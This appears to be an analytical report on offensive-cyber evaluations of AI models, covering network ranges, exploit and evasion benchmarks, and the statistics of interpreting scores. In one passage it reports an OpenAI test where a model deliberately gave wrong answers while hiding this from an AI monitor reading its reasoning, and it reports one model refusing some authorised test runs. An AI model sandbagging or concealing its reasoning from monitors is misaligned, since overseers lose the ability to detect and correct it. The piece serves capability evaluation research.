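| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5's network score is about twice its website score, but the two aren't comparable because the website columns count flaws, the network columns count machines, and the models had more than three times as many steps for the network tasks.

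The six systems rank in almost the same order on both sets of tasks. GPT-5.5 scores only slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on websites, but twice as high on networks. Someone who saw only the website results would badly underestimate the gap on networks.

That gap is uncertain for two reasons. First, the network percentages are consistent with a total of only 41 scored machines in eight networks, and difficulty varied widely between networks. The best systems took over nearly every machine in some networks and got no further than the entry point in others, so a large lead in two or three networks could produce most of GPT-5.5's overall advantage. Second, Opus 4.7's score excludes 12 runs that it stopped because it refused to attack the target. If all 12 happened without hints, they were half of its 24 runs without hints.

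The time limit may also have affected the slower systems. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes per run and Kimi-2.6 averaged 104, so many of their runs probably ended at the two-hour limit. GPT-5.5 averaged 85 minutes.

#### What the models missed inside the network

The models gained most on websites from learning where the flaws were, but knowing where the machines were inside a network helped much less. Several systems barely improved when Liu and colleagues gave them a map of the network. Hints about specific weaknesses and the location of leaked passwords helped more, raising GPT-5.5's average from 31.7% to 46.3%, or from about 13 to 19 of the 41 machines.

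Mapping the network wasn't the main problem. Liu and colleagues describe two other failures. One was that the models wasted steps on machines with no usable weakness. An experienced penetration tester considers what a machine does and what it might lead to before spending hours on it, but the models often didn't do this.

The other failure was not searching a system systematically after breaking into it. In one network, the first target was the company's internal wiki. The intended route from there was to find a password stored in the wiki, use it to open the company's code repository, find a new flaw in another application's code, and exploit that flaw to take control of the next machine. The models took over the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they never found the rest of the route. None of the six systems solved these cases without hints.

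GPT-5.5 chained several steps in other runs. In one, it took over a reporting application, found an administrator's password in a database, and used it to get into a second part of the network. From there it reached a third part and compromised another machine. It failed to obtain the password for the last service, so it didn't take over the whole network.

Exploit writing sometimes determined how far GPT-5.5 got. In one attempt at a vulnerable messaging service, it used a standard hacking toolkit, which didn't work. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. A model that wrote better exploits would therefore probably get a higher network score even if it were no better at reconnaissance.

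The models had mixed results on the defended networks. When antivirus software deleted a program that a model had installed, the model could modify it and quickly regain access. But the models also repeatedly set off decoy services and left warnings in the logs. Only some of the networks have a simulated defender that reacts, so these mistakes often had no consequences.

### Different scaffolds and leftover footholds

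AgentCyberRange leaves out attacks on Windows domains, the systems that many companies use to manage their accounts and computers. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, tests these attacks in its Cyber Weapon Index. One of the index's two scores measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in programs without seeing their source code, and the other measures how far it gets through a live Windows network. Booz Allen calculates the scores from network traffic and the machines' logs, so a model can't raise them by exaggerating its success.

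The network score seems to depend heavily on the scaffold. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that only Claude Mythos finished the network attack, and that a cheap scaffold then closed the gap. The first ranking was therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a weaker model.

Liu and colleagues had less success with a different scaffold, PentestGPT-V2, which is designed for penetration testing. They ran it on the cases that all six systems had failed, including the one with the wiki, and it failed them too. It could do basic reconnaissance and test for flaws, but it didn't search for passwords and internal information either. The two results may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues tested it only on cases that every other system had already failed.

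A model can also get help from an earlier attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same target. A range that isn't cleaned between runs could therefore inflate later models' scores. Liu and colleagues avoid this by resetting their networks after every run. If a real company doesn't fully clean up after a break-in, the next one could be cheaper for the attacker.

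### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, the AISI range that would take an expert about 20 hours, is a single chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The network is undefended, and AISI acknowledges that models are not penalized for setting off alerts.

Each model usually gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI reports the average number of steps completed per run and how many runs reached the end. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

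Those averages make Mythos Preview look more consistent than it was. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. Its incomplete runs therefore got only slightly further on average than Opus 4.6 did. Most of the difference in the averages came from the three complete runs.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at first, according to gentic.news, and AISI later reported 3 of 10. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

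With so few runs, these differences could easily be chance. If two equally good versions of a model completed 9 of 20 runs between them, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would still happen about 37% of the time. The difference between 2 and 3 is no evidence of improvement. Part of the evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was really better is that it also completed a second range, Cooling Tower. If AISI is right that it was better, a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release.

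The scores probably understate what these models can do, since AISI expects the models to keep improving if given more than 100 million tokens. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost only about $85, so money is a minor obstacle.

#### Why a model gets stuck

The number of steps a model completes on a cyber range shows where it stopped, but not always why. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI tested. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the technical skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

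The difference matters when predicting a model's other scores. A model that lacks one technical skill might do well on any attack that doesn't need it, but one that can't sustain a long plan would probably struggle with all long attacks, even if it knew how to do each step.

A model's speed in the early steps is also a poor predictor of how far it will get. GLM-5.2 would have ranked first for efficiency in a test of only the first seven steps.

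#### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower simulates an industrial network, where some of the computers control physical equipment. The first models to try it got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that come before the attack on the control system, so their failures don't show that they are bad at attacking control systems.

This can happen in any range where the subtasks must be completed in a fixed order. The later subtasks test only the models that complete the earlier ones, and every other model scores zero on them regardless of skill. To measure skill with control systems separately, an evaluator would have to start the models at a point in the network next to one.

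The newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. These runs were also the first evidence from this range that a model could handle the industrial part as well as the IT part.

### Zero Energy

AISI's main ranges in spring 2026, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, both contained attack routes that AISI had planted for models to find. AISI has since built harder ranges, and the hardest so far, Zero Energy, has no planted route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit an attack path by itself in a network that experts designed to be secure.

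#### The network and the goal

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate Windows systems for accounts and computers, one each for the office, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and the machines run protective software. The attacker has a computer with access to the network but no username or password.

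The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network and prove it by recovering the scrambled form of the main administrator's password. They were given only this goal.

The Last Ones differs from Zero Energy in several ways at once:

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Way to the goal | A planted chain of 32 steps | No planted route |
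| Security | Weak | Hardened design, reviewed by experts |
| Defences during the attack | None | Automatic protection, but nobody responding |
| Intended start | Inside the network | Outside the protected part of the network |
| First completed by | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder, but can't put a number on how much.

#### Twelve out of twelve

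AISI tested three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solution | No solution |

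GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated technical fault cut it short. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer.

The five hours in Constantin's headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it, not the model with a human attacker.

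Twelve successes in a row don't guarantee success every time. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would still succeed in all twelve about one time in 20. All the runs were also on the same network, which is a bigger limitation. The runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve Zero Energy reliably, but provide much less evidence about how it would do on a different network.

Both Astra models succeeded every time, so the success rate doesn't distinguish them. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast and cost 61% less. This might reflect greater skill, but faster computers would also shorten a run, and cheaper tokens would lower its cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than AISI allows for The Last Ones.

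The sharpest contrast is with GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, The Decoder reported that it had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. A few months later it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Still, the best score on a weakly defended network with a planted route did not guarantee success on a hardened network without one. The two ranges differ in so many ways that the results can't show whether the missing route or the stronger security caused the failures.

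Short tests gave hardly any sign of this gap. In Irregular's short network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had been only six points behind GPT-6 Astra.

#### Research during an attack

AISI was particularly struck by how the two Astra models got into Zero Energy. In its earlier ranges, models had mostly succeeded by applying known techniques, but the Astra models treated the network as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses about how a protected service worked and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools when the existing ones didn't work. The work drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of network protocols and operating systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

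This makes it harder to treat moving through a network as a separate skill. In a weakly defended network, an attacker can get far by finding passwords and choosing the right machines. In a hardened one, they may also have to discover a new weakness and write an exploit for it. Tests of vulnerability research and exploit writing measure those same skills. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on exploit tests, and this improvement may have contributed to its success on Zero Energy. AISI's runs can't show how much it contributed, because they don't score the skills separately.

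GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra apparently combined clues from several machines, whereas models in AgentCyberRange took over a wiki and then didn't search it. But AISI used different models, scaffolds and networks from Liu and colleagues. GPT-5.5 also had at most two hours for each network in AgentCyberRange, while the typical successful run on Zero Energy took 15 hours or more.

#### How realistic the network was

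Zero Energy is more realistic than The Last Ones, but still easier to attack in some ways than a well-defended company. Automatic protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, watched or responded to the alerts. A model could therefore spend 40 hours testing ideas without anybody locking it out. RAND argues that evaluators should add active defenders, partly because AI may soon score near the maximum on ranges that lack them.

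AISI also had to turn off a built-in Windows feature that helps protect stored login details, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later, so a fully updated network might have been harder to break into.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old clutter. Zorz quotes AISI as saying that a network without cloud services is unusual today. The small network could make the attack easier, because the attacker has less to sort through, or harder, because there are fewer possible mistakes to exploit and no employees to trick.

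AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't apply to the public versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky requests, and vets customers who want broader access. The test may also understate the models' abilities, because they had no internet access or human help. AISI believes that a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve the results.

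#### An accidental head start

AISI intended the models to start outside the protected part of the network, take over an outward-facing machine, and then work their way in. A network configuration mistake let them skip this stage. They had no passwords, but they could reach the protected internal services directly, almost as if an earlier attacker had gained a foothold.

Zero Energy therefore didn't test whether the Astra models could break in from outside. They may well be able to, given their success against browsers and other real products, but nobody has yet tested the whole sequence on this range.

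The mistake matters less for comparing the models, since all three presumably had the same head start and GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with it. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version of the range, starting some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside it.

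## The same models scored on several subtasks

Zero Energy gives one result for a whole attack, so comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on individual skills requires separate tests under the same conditions. Irregular has run such tests on several OpenAI models, and its tests cover evasion, which few other testers score separately.

### Why a single tester makes a fairer comparison

When different testers score two models, the scaffold, token budget, safety filters or grading could explain the gap. The effects of these conditions largely cancel out when one tester keeps them the same and runs both models on the same tasks at about the same time.

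Scores published at different times may not be comparable because testers keep changing their methods. Between its July and September system cards, OpenAI adjusted its scoring of ExploitBench and updated the systems that run it, which raised scores slightly. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's September score with GPT-5.6 Sol's July score would therefore slightly overstate Astra's performance relative to Sol's.

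Using one tester doesn't remove every distortion. A scaffold may suit one model better than the other, and the evasion tasks may be harder than the network tasks.

### Irregular's three suites

The smallest tests are the Atomic Challenges, 22 tasks with one objective each. They cover three domains:

- Network attack simulation: mapping networks, and dealing with protocols, firewalls and file servers.
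- Vulnerability research and exploitation: reverse engineering, code review, cryptography and exploit writing. Finding and exploiting flaws therefore share a score.
- Evasion, tested against existing security and monitoring tools.

CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage attacks in which a model must plan, adapt and recover when a step fails. FrontierCyber is the suite of real, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws.

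The table combines two rounds of testing. The July scores come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, which gives more details of the same tests. The September scores come from Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol (September) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
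| Network attack simulation | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench, average | About 25% | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 11 of 205 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

In the September round, GPT-6 Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's results on long scenarios and real products, but it scored only one point higher on evasion. Astra's ratio of successes to failures was 3.9 times Sol's on CyScenarioBench, 3.5 times on FrontierCyber and 1.04 times on evasion. The other two domains can't be compared this way because a score of 100% leaves no failures to count.

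GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 66% of its attempts at the scenarios it could solve, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 45%. The newer model was therefore probably more reliable on the scenarios both could solve. Irregular estimated that GPT-6 Astra's cost per success across all three suites was roughly a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

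GPT-6 Astra showed no measurable gain in evasion over GPT-5.6 Sol, so weak evasion is unlikely to be what stopped Sol in most of the scenarios that only Astra solved.

Irregular's reports on older models describe a similar unevenness in words. *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found strong performance on single tasks, particularly in networks and vulnerability research, but weaker performance in long scenarios and when decisions were urgent. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved every small task and more scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. GPT-5.5 still had weaknesses, including in operational security (keeping an attack hidden and hard to trace).

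### How far one model's scores move on a retest

Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol twice, and the two sets of scores give a rough idea of how much results can vary under the same model name. On the small tasks, the model scored 4 points lower the second time in network attacks, 6 lower in vulnerability research and exploitation, and 5 lower in evasion. Its score fell by 1 point on CyScenarioBench and rose by 5 on FrontierCyber.

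Some of the tests had changed. CyScenarioBench shrank from 11 scenarios to 10. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 11 and later 6 of the 10, which is consistent with Irregular having dropped a scenario the model could solve. FrontierCyber grew from 197 challenges to 226. The Atomic Challenges still had 22 tasks in the same three domains, and Irregular reports no change to them.

Scores fell in all three Atomic domains. This would happen by chance about one time in eight, so it could be bad luck, but a change in conditions, such as internet access, could also explain it. The September tests had no internet access, while in a July challenge GPT-5.6 Sol could see a code change that developers had made less than an hour before the test began.

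These shifts of 4 to 6 points help in judging the differences between models:

- Evasion shows no trend. The four scores run from 51% to 56%, a range no wider than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's own two results.
- GPT-6 Astra's six-point gain in network attacks may not be a gain at all, since GPT-5.5 had already scored 100%.
- The gain in vulnerability research and exploitation is probably real. GPT-6 Astra scored 15 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol did in the same round, and 8 points more than any earlier result in the table.
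- The 32-point gain on CyScenarioBench is far too large for a retest effect of this size, although ten scenarios are a small sample.

Comparing results across the two rounds would have exaggerated progress on real products. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierCyber success rate in September was four times GPT-5.6 Sol's in July, but 2.5 times Sol's when both models were tested on the September version.

### The two tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved

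GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. Irregular doesn't say which two it failed, but both must be evasion tasks, because the model averaged 100% in the other two domains. Each of the three domains has at least one task, so none can have more than 20, and a single unsolved task would limit a domain's average to 95% at most.

The evasion average can then be split up. Suppose there are $n$ evasion tasks with the same number of attempts at each. The model never solved two of them and averaged 52% overall, so its average on the rest is

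$$\frac{0.52\,n}{n-2}$$

GPT-6 Astra's 52% average on evasion includes two tasks it failed every time, so its success rate on the rest was higher. There must be at least five evasion tasks, because with only four, its success rate on the other two would have to exceed 100%. If there were five, it succeeded in about 87% of its attempts at the other three, and if there were ten, it succeeded in 65% of its attempts at the other eight.

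In July, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each solved all 22 tasks at least once, including every evasion task. If the tasks are the same, GPT-6 Astra failed every attempt at two tasks that both older models had solved. This may be chance, since a model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time. But at a 50% success rate, that falls to 3%, so chance is a poor explanation if the older models solved these tasks regularly.

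A model can get much better at one kind of concealment without improving at another. OpenAI also tested whether its models could hide their intentions from an AI monitor that reads their reasoning, by telling them to answer questions wrongly on purpose and avoid getting caught. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. This tests control over written reasoning, whereas Irregular's evasion tasks test whether security tools detect what a model does on a computer.

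### Real products by difficulty

Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges into four bands by predicted difficulty.

| Band | GPT-5.5 (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol (September) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 (7%) | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 5 of 80 (6%) | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 3 of 69 (4%) | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

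The gain between the two September columns was 49 points on Easy challenges, 15 on Medium and 22 on Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher on Hard challenges than on Easy ones in September, which is another sign that the difficulty ratings are rough.

Its success rate on Hard challenges nearly tripled between July and September. The challenges within each difficulty band may have changed, because Irregular revises its ratings after seeing how models solve the tasks. The number of challenges also varied depending on which devices were available for testing.

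No model has solved an Elite challenge, but seven challenges are too few to show that GPT-6 Astra can't. A model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about one time in 20. The result suggests that Elite challenges are harder than Hard ones, because at its 39% success rate on Hard challenges, GPT-6 Astra would fail seven in a row only about 3% of the time.

Models can succeed on FrontierCyber by using quite different skills. In the July challenge with the recent code change, GPT-5.6 Sol had to run code outside a sandbox. It noticed a repair developers had made to the program's source code 55 minutes before the test began, and inferred that the installed version might still have the flaw. It had a working exploit within about five hours of the repair. Users didn't get the repaired version until four days later. The model had to recognise what the repair meant and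 write an exploit, but it didn't have to find the flaw, because the developers already had.

Other successes did start with a new discovery. GPT-6 Astra found a memory error in a widely used database system and exploited it to run its own code there. It also found one in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so attacking an ordinary user would have required another flaw. On an up-to-date phone, it found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them.

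The totals don't reflect even large differences in severity. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more challenges than GPT-5.5 in July, but GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe zero-days. Irregular rated GPT-5.6 Sol as equal to or slightly stronger than GPT-5.5.

### AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI tested the same two models before GPT-5.6 Sol's release and found a clearer difference, according to the GPT-5.6 system card.

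| AISI test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Expert CTF tasks | 85.0% ± 11.6% | 95.0% ± 9.8% |
| The Last Ones, complete runs | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Doing Life, runs that reached step 21 of 23 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Doing Life is a range with antivirus software on every machine and some older, weaker network features switched off. AISI rates it about as difficult overall as The Last Ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol never finished it.

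GPT-5.6 Sol looks like a much better attacker than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, but the two models score only about three points apart on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, even though both tests involve long attacks. AISI's result on The Last Ones could be partly luck, because two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 and 2 about 7% of the time. Or the newer model may have improved at something that The Last Ones measures and CyScenarioBench doesn't.

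GPT-5.5's average score on expert CTF tasks also rose on a retest. AISI had earlier reported 71.4%, 14 points lower than in the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. Changes in tasks or budgets may explain the difference.

### EVMbench: finding, repairing and exploiting

EVMbench tests three skills on one type of target, smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three modes:

- Detect: the model audits the code and gets credit for each flaw that human auditors had found.
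- Patch: the model has to remove a flaw without breaking the contract.
- Exploit: the model has to drain money from a contract on a private test blockchain.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports the best scores on EVMbench at its launch in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and repaired 41.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 led on detection with 45.6%. Exploitation scores had risen quickly. In *Introducing EVMbench*, Paradigm, the investment firm that built the benchmark with OpenAI, says the best models scored below 20% on exploitation when the project started.

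Models score higher here on exploiting flaws than on finding them, but the modes use different sets of flaws. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists 120 flaws in Detect, 45 in Patch and 24 in Exploit. Exploit also has a clearer stopping point, because the task is finished when the money is gone. In Detect, models sometimes stop after finding one flaw even though the contract has more.

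Testing agents with and without hints gives a better comparison because the tasks stay the same. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators found one agent's exploit score rose from 65.2% to 95.7% with human-written hints. GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws in Patch when told which mechanism was broken. Most of the difficulty with these flaws was therefore in finding them.

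#### The independent rerun

Peng and colleagues reran the Detect and Exploit tasks with more models in early 2026. The table shows one result per model, using the high-effort setting for the two GPT models.

| Model | Detect | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3% | 23.6% |
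| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 22.5% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 45.8% |

Models that scored high on detecting flaws did not tend to score high on exploiting them. Gemini 3.1 Pro found twice as many flaws as Gemini 3 Pro but did worse at exploiting them. Across all 15 combinations of model and settings scored on both tests, the rank correlation between detection and exploit scores is about −0.2.

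Much of this could be noise in the Exploit scores. That mode has only 24 flaws, and most models made a single attempt. GPT-5.2 scored between 16.7% and 37.5% across its four effort settings, with the best result at the lowest effort and the worst at medium. Sonnet 4.6's lead over Opus 4.6 is two-thirds of one flaw. The Detect scores, which cover 120 flaws, are steadier.

Opus 4.6 scored about the same on Detect in the launch results and the rerun, at 45.6% and 47.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex, however, scored 72% on Exploit at the launch but no more than 49.7% at any effort setting in the rerun. This drop is larger than most of the gaps between models, so picking a model for exploiting smart contracts from either ranking would be risky.

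Some of the benchmark's answers are also wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart-contract security company, found at least four flaws labelled high severity that attackers couldn't exploit in practice. A model that correctly ignores them loses credit in Detect. The mode also doesn't penalise false positives, so a model can report flaws that don't exist without losing credit.

#### Real attacks after the models' release

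Peng and colleagues then collected 22 real attacks that happened after the release of every model they tested. Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases with a usable result, or 65%, and GPT-5.3-Codex identified it in 13 of 22. Five models tried to exploit the 22 contracts, with up to six hours for each, but none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

Many models spent most of their time reading code and checking the state of the blockchain without settling on a plan. Others gave up after several failed transactions, or couldn't combine the necessary steps. Peng and colleagues conclude that finding flaws isn't the main obstacle in real attacks.

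That is too strong as a general conclusion, because other researchers got models of the same period to exploit real contracts. On SCONE-bench, Xiao, Killian and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced exploits worth $4.6 million against contracts that real attackers had hit after the models' training data ended. Opus 4.5 is older than Opus 4.6, which failed every time in the rerun. The different outcomes probably come from the choice of contracts, the tools or the number of attempts. The zero shows that finding the flaw wasn't enough in that set-up, but it doesn't show that these models couldn't exploit new flaws.

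### What the developers test themselves

OpenAI's own tests are narrower than Irregular's. They also changed a lot between the July and September system cards, as older tests became saturated.

| Part of an attack | OpenAI's tests in July | OpenAI's tests in September |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed puzzles | 63 CTF tasks | Retired |
| Attacking web applications from outside | CVE-Bench | Retired |
| Finding flaws in large programs | SEC-Bench Pro, VulnLMP | SEC-Bench Pro, expert-supervised tests |
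| Writing exploits for known flaws | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | The same, plus the rebuilt ExploitBench |
| Finding and exploiting new flaws | VulnLMP | Sandbox Bench, expert-supervised tests |
| Reverse engineering | Part of the CTF set | SRE-Bench |
| Attacks across a network | Left to Irregular and AISI | Left to Irregular |
| Evasion | Left to Irregular | Left to Irregular |
| Persistence | No separate test | No separate test |

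The September tests cover vulnerabilities, exploits and reverse engineering in much more detail than the rest of an attack. CVE-Bench was the test that required a model to probe real web applications remotely, without source code. OpenAI also valued it as a measure of consistency, partly because some detection systems are less likely to notice a model that needs fewer attempts. Its retirement leaves OpenAI's own tests with less coverage of breaking in from outside.

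In VulnLMP, GPT-5.6 Sol worked for days on widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. It found credible memory errors and sometimes gained partial control, but it never built a complete exploit. OpenAI concluded that the model was held back mainly by its judgement in writing exploits, such as deciding which leads deserved more work, rather than by the breadth of its search. On EVMbench's smart contracts, by contrast, most of the difficulty had been in finding the flaw.

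SRE-Bench, new in September, gives a model 262 finished programs and six objectives to meet for each. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin on the first attempt and still did with more attempts. Within four tries, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the programs, which already nearly saturates the test, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

OpenAI has also changed how it uses some tests. In July, it treated ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro as background information. By September, they were part of its main evidence that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability on its risk scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again separates the tests used to make this judgement from those included only for information.

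The exploit tests that Anthropic has published, on browsers, kernels, ordinary programs and smart contracts, likewise end once the exploit works. They provide little evidence of what a Claude model could do after getting into a company's network. The best public evidence on that comes from outside testers such as AISI, whose scaffolds and budgets differ from Anthropic's. Combining the two sets of results therefore loses the main advantage of using a single tester, which is more consistent test conditions.

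## When a gap between scores comes from the test

Even with a single tester, some tests make a model look uneven when its skills are similar, and others hide a real difference.

### Long chains with no partial credit

Suppose an attack has $n$ steps, the model gets each one right with the same chance $p$, and no step affects another. The chance of finishing is then $p^n$. If a run ends at the first failure, the average number of steps completed is

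$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^n = \frac{p(1-p^n)}{1-p}$$

For a 32-step attack, this gives:

| Reliability per step | Runs that finish | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

A model with a 95% chance of completing each step would score 95% on a test of single steps and 19% on the full attack. If that chance rose to 99%, the share of finished runs would almost quadruple, but the average number of completed steps would be only 1.8 times as high.

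This calculation fits real attacks poorly, mainly because an attacker can often retry a failed step. If the model detects every failure and gets one more try at the step, with the same 95% chance of success, its reliability per step rises to 99.75% and it finishes 92% of runs instead of 19%. Better error checking could therefore greatly raise the score on a long attack without any improvement in hacking technique. Retries don't help if the model repeats the same mistake or the failed attempt has locked the account.

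Steps also differ in difficulty. On The Last Ones, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16. For these averages, the formula gives completion rates of about 46% and 21%, but the models finished 30% and 0% of runs. There were too few runs to be sure, but we would expect this shortfall if runs tend to get stuck at a few hard steps.

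Researchers have had a similar argument about language models in general. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abrupt gains come from the choice of metric. For example, as models got larger, their arithmetic seemed to improve suddenly when only fully correct answers counted, but smoothly when partly correct answers earned credit. Jason Wei, who had helped popularise the idea of sudden gains, replied that people often care about getting a fully correct answer. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that some abilities stayed at chance level until training had passed a certain point, even on smooth metrics.

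An attacker who needs the database gains nothing from an attack that stops at step 25, so a jump in finished runs is a real change in danger. But it isn't evidence of a jump in any single skill. Step counts and the places where runs stopped help distinguish a jump in finished runs from a jump in skill.

### Ceilings and floors

A saturated test can't show a gain, which is one reason for AISI's 2.5-million-token cap. Scores close to zero are harder to interpret, because a task that nobody has solved may be very difficult, broken or impossible. Some of the flaws in *ExploitGym*, for example, may be impossible to exploit.

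Gaps between models also shrink when both score close to zero. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government testers ran two unnamed models on two sets of CTF tasks. On InterCode-CTF, Model E scored 67.5% and Model F 56.5%, a gap of 11 points. On the harder Cybench, they scored 10.5% and 8.2%, a gap of about two points. Model E's ratio of successes to failures was 1.6 times Model F's on InterCode-CTF and 1.3 times on Cybench, so most of the narrowing comes from the low scores on Cybench.

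### Putting subtasks on one scale

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a more systematic correction. It uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, an AI model with ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

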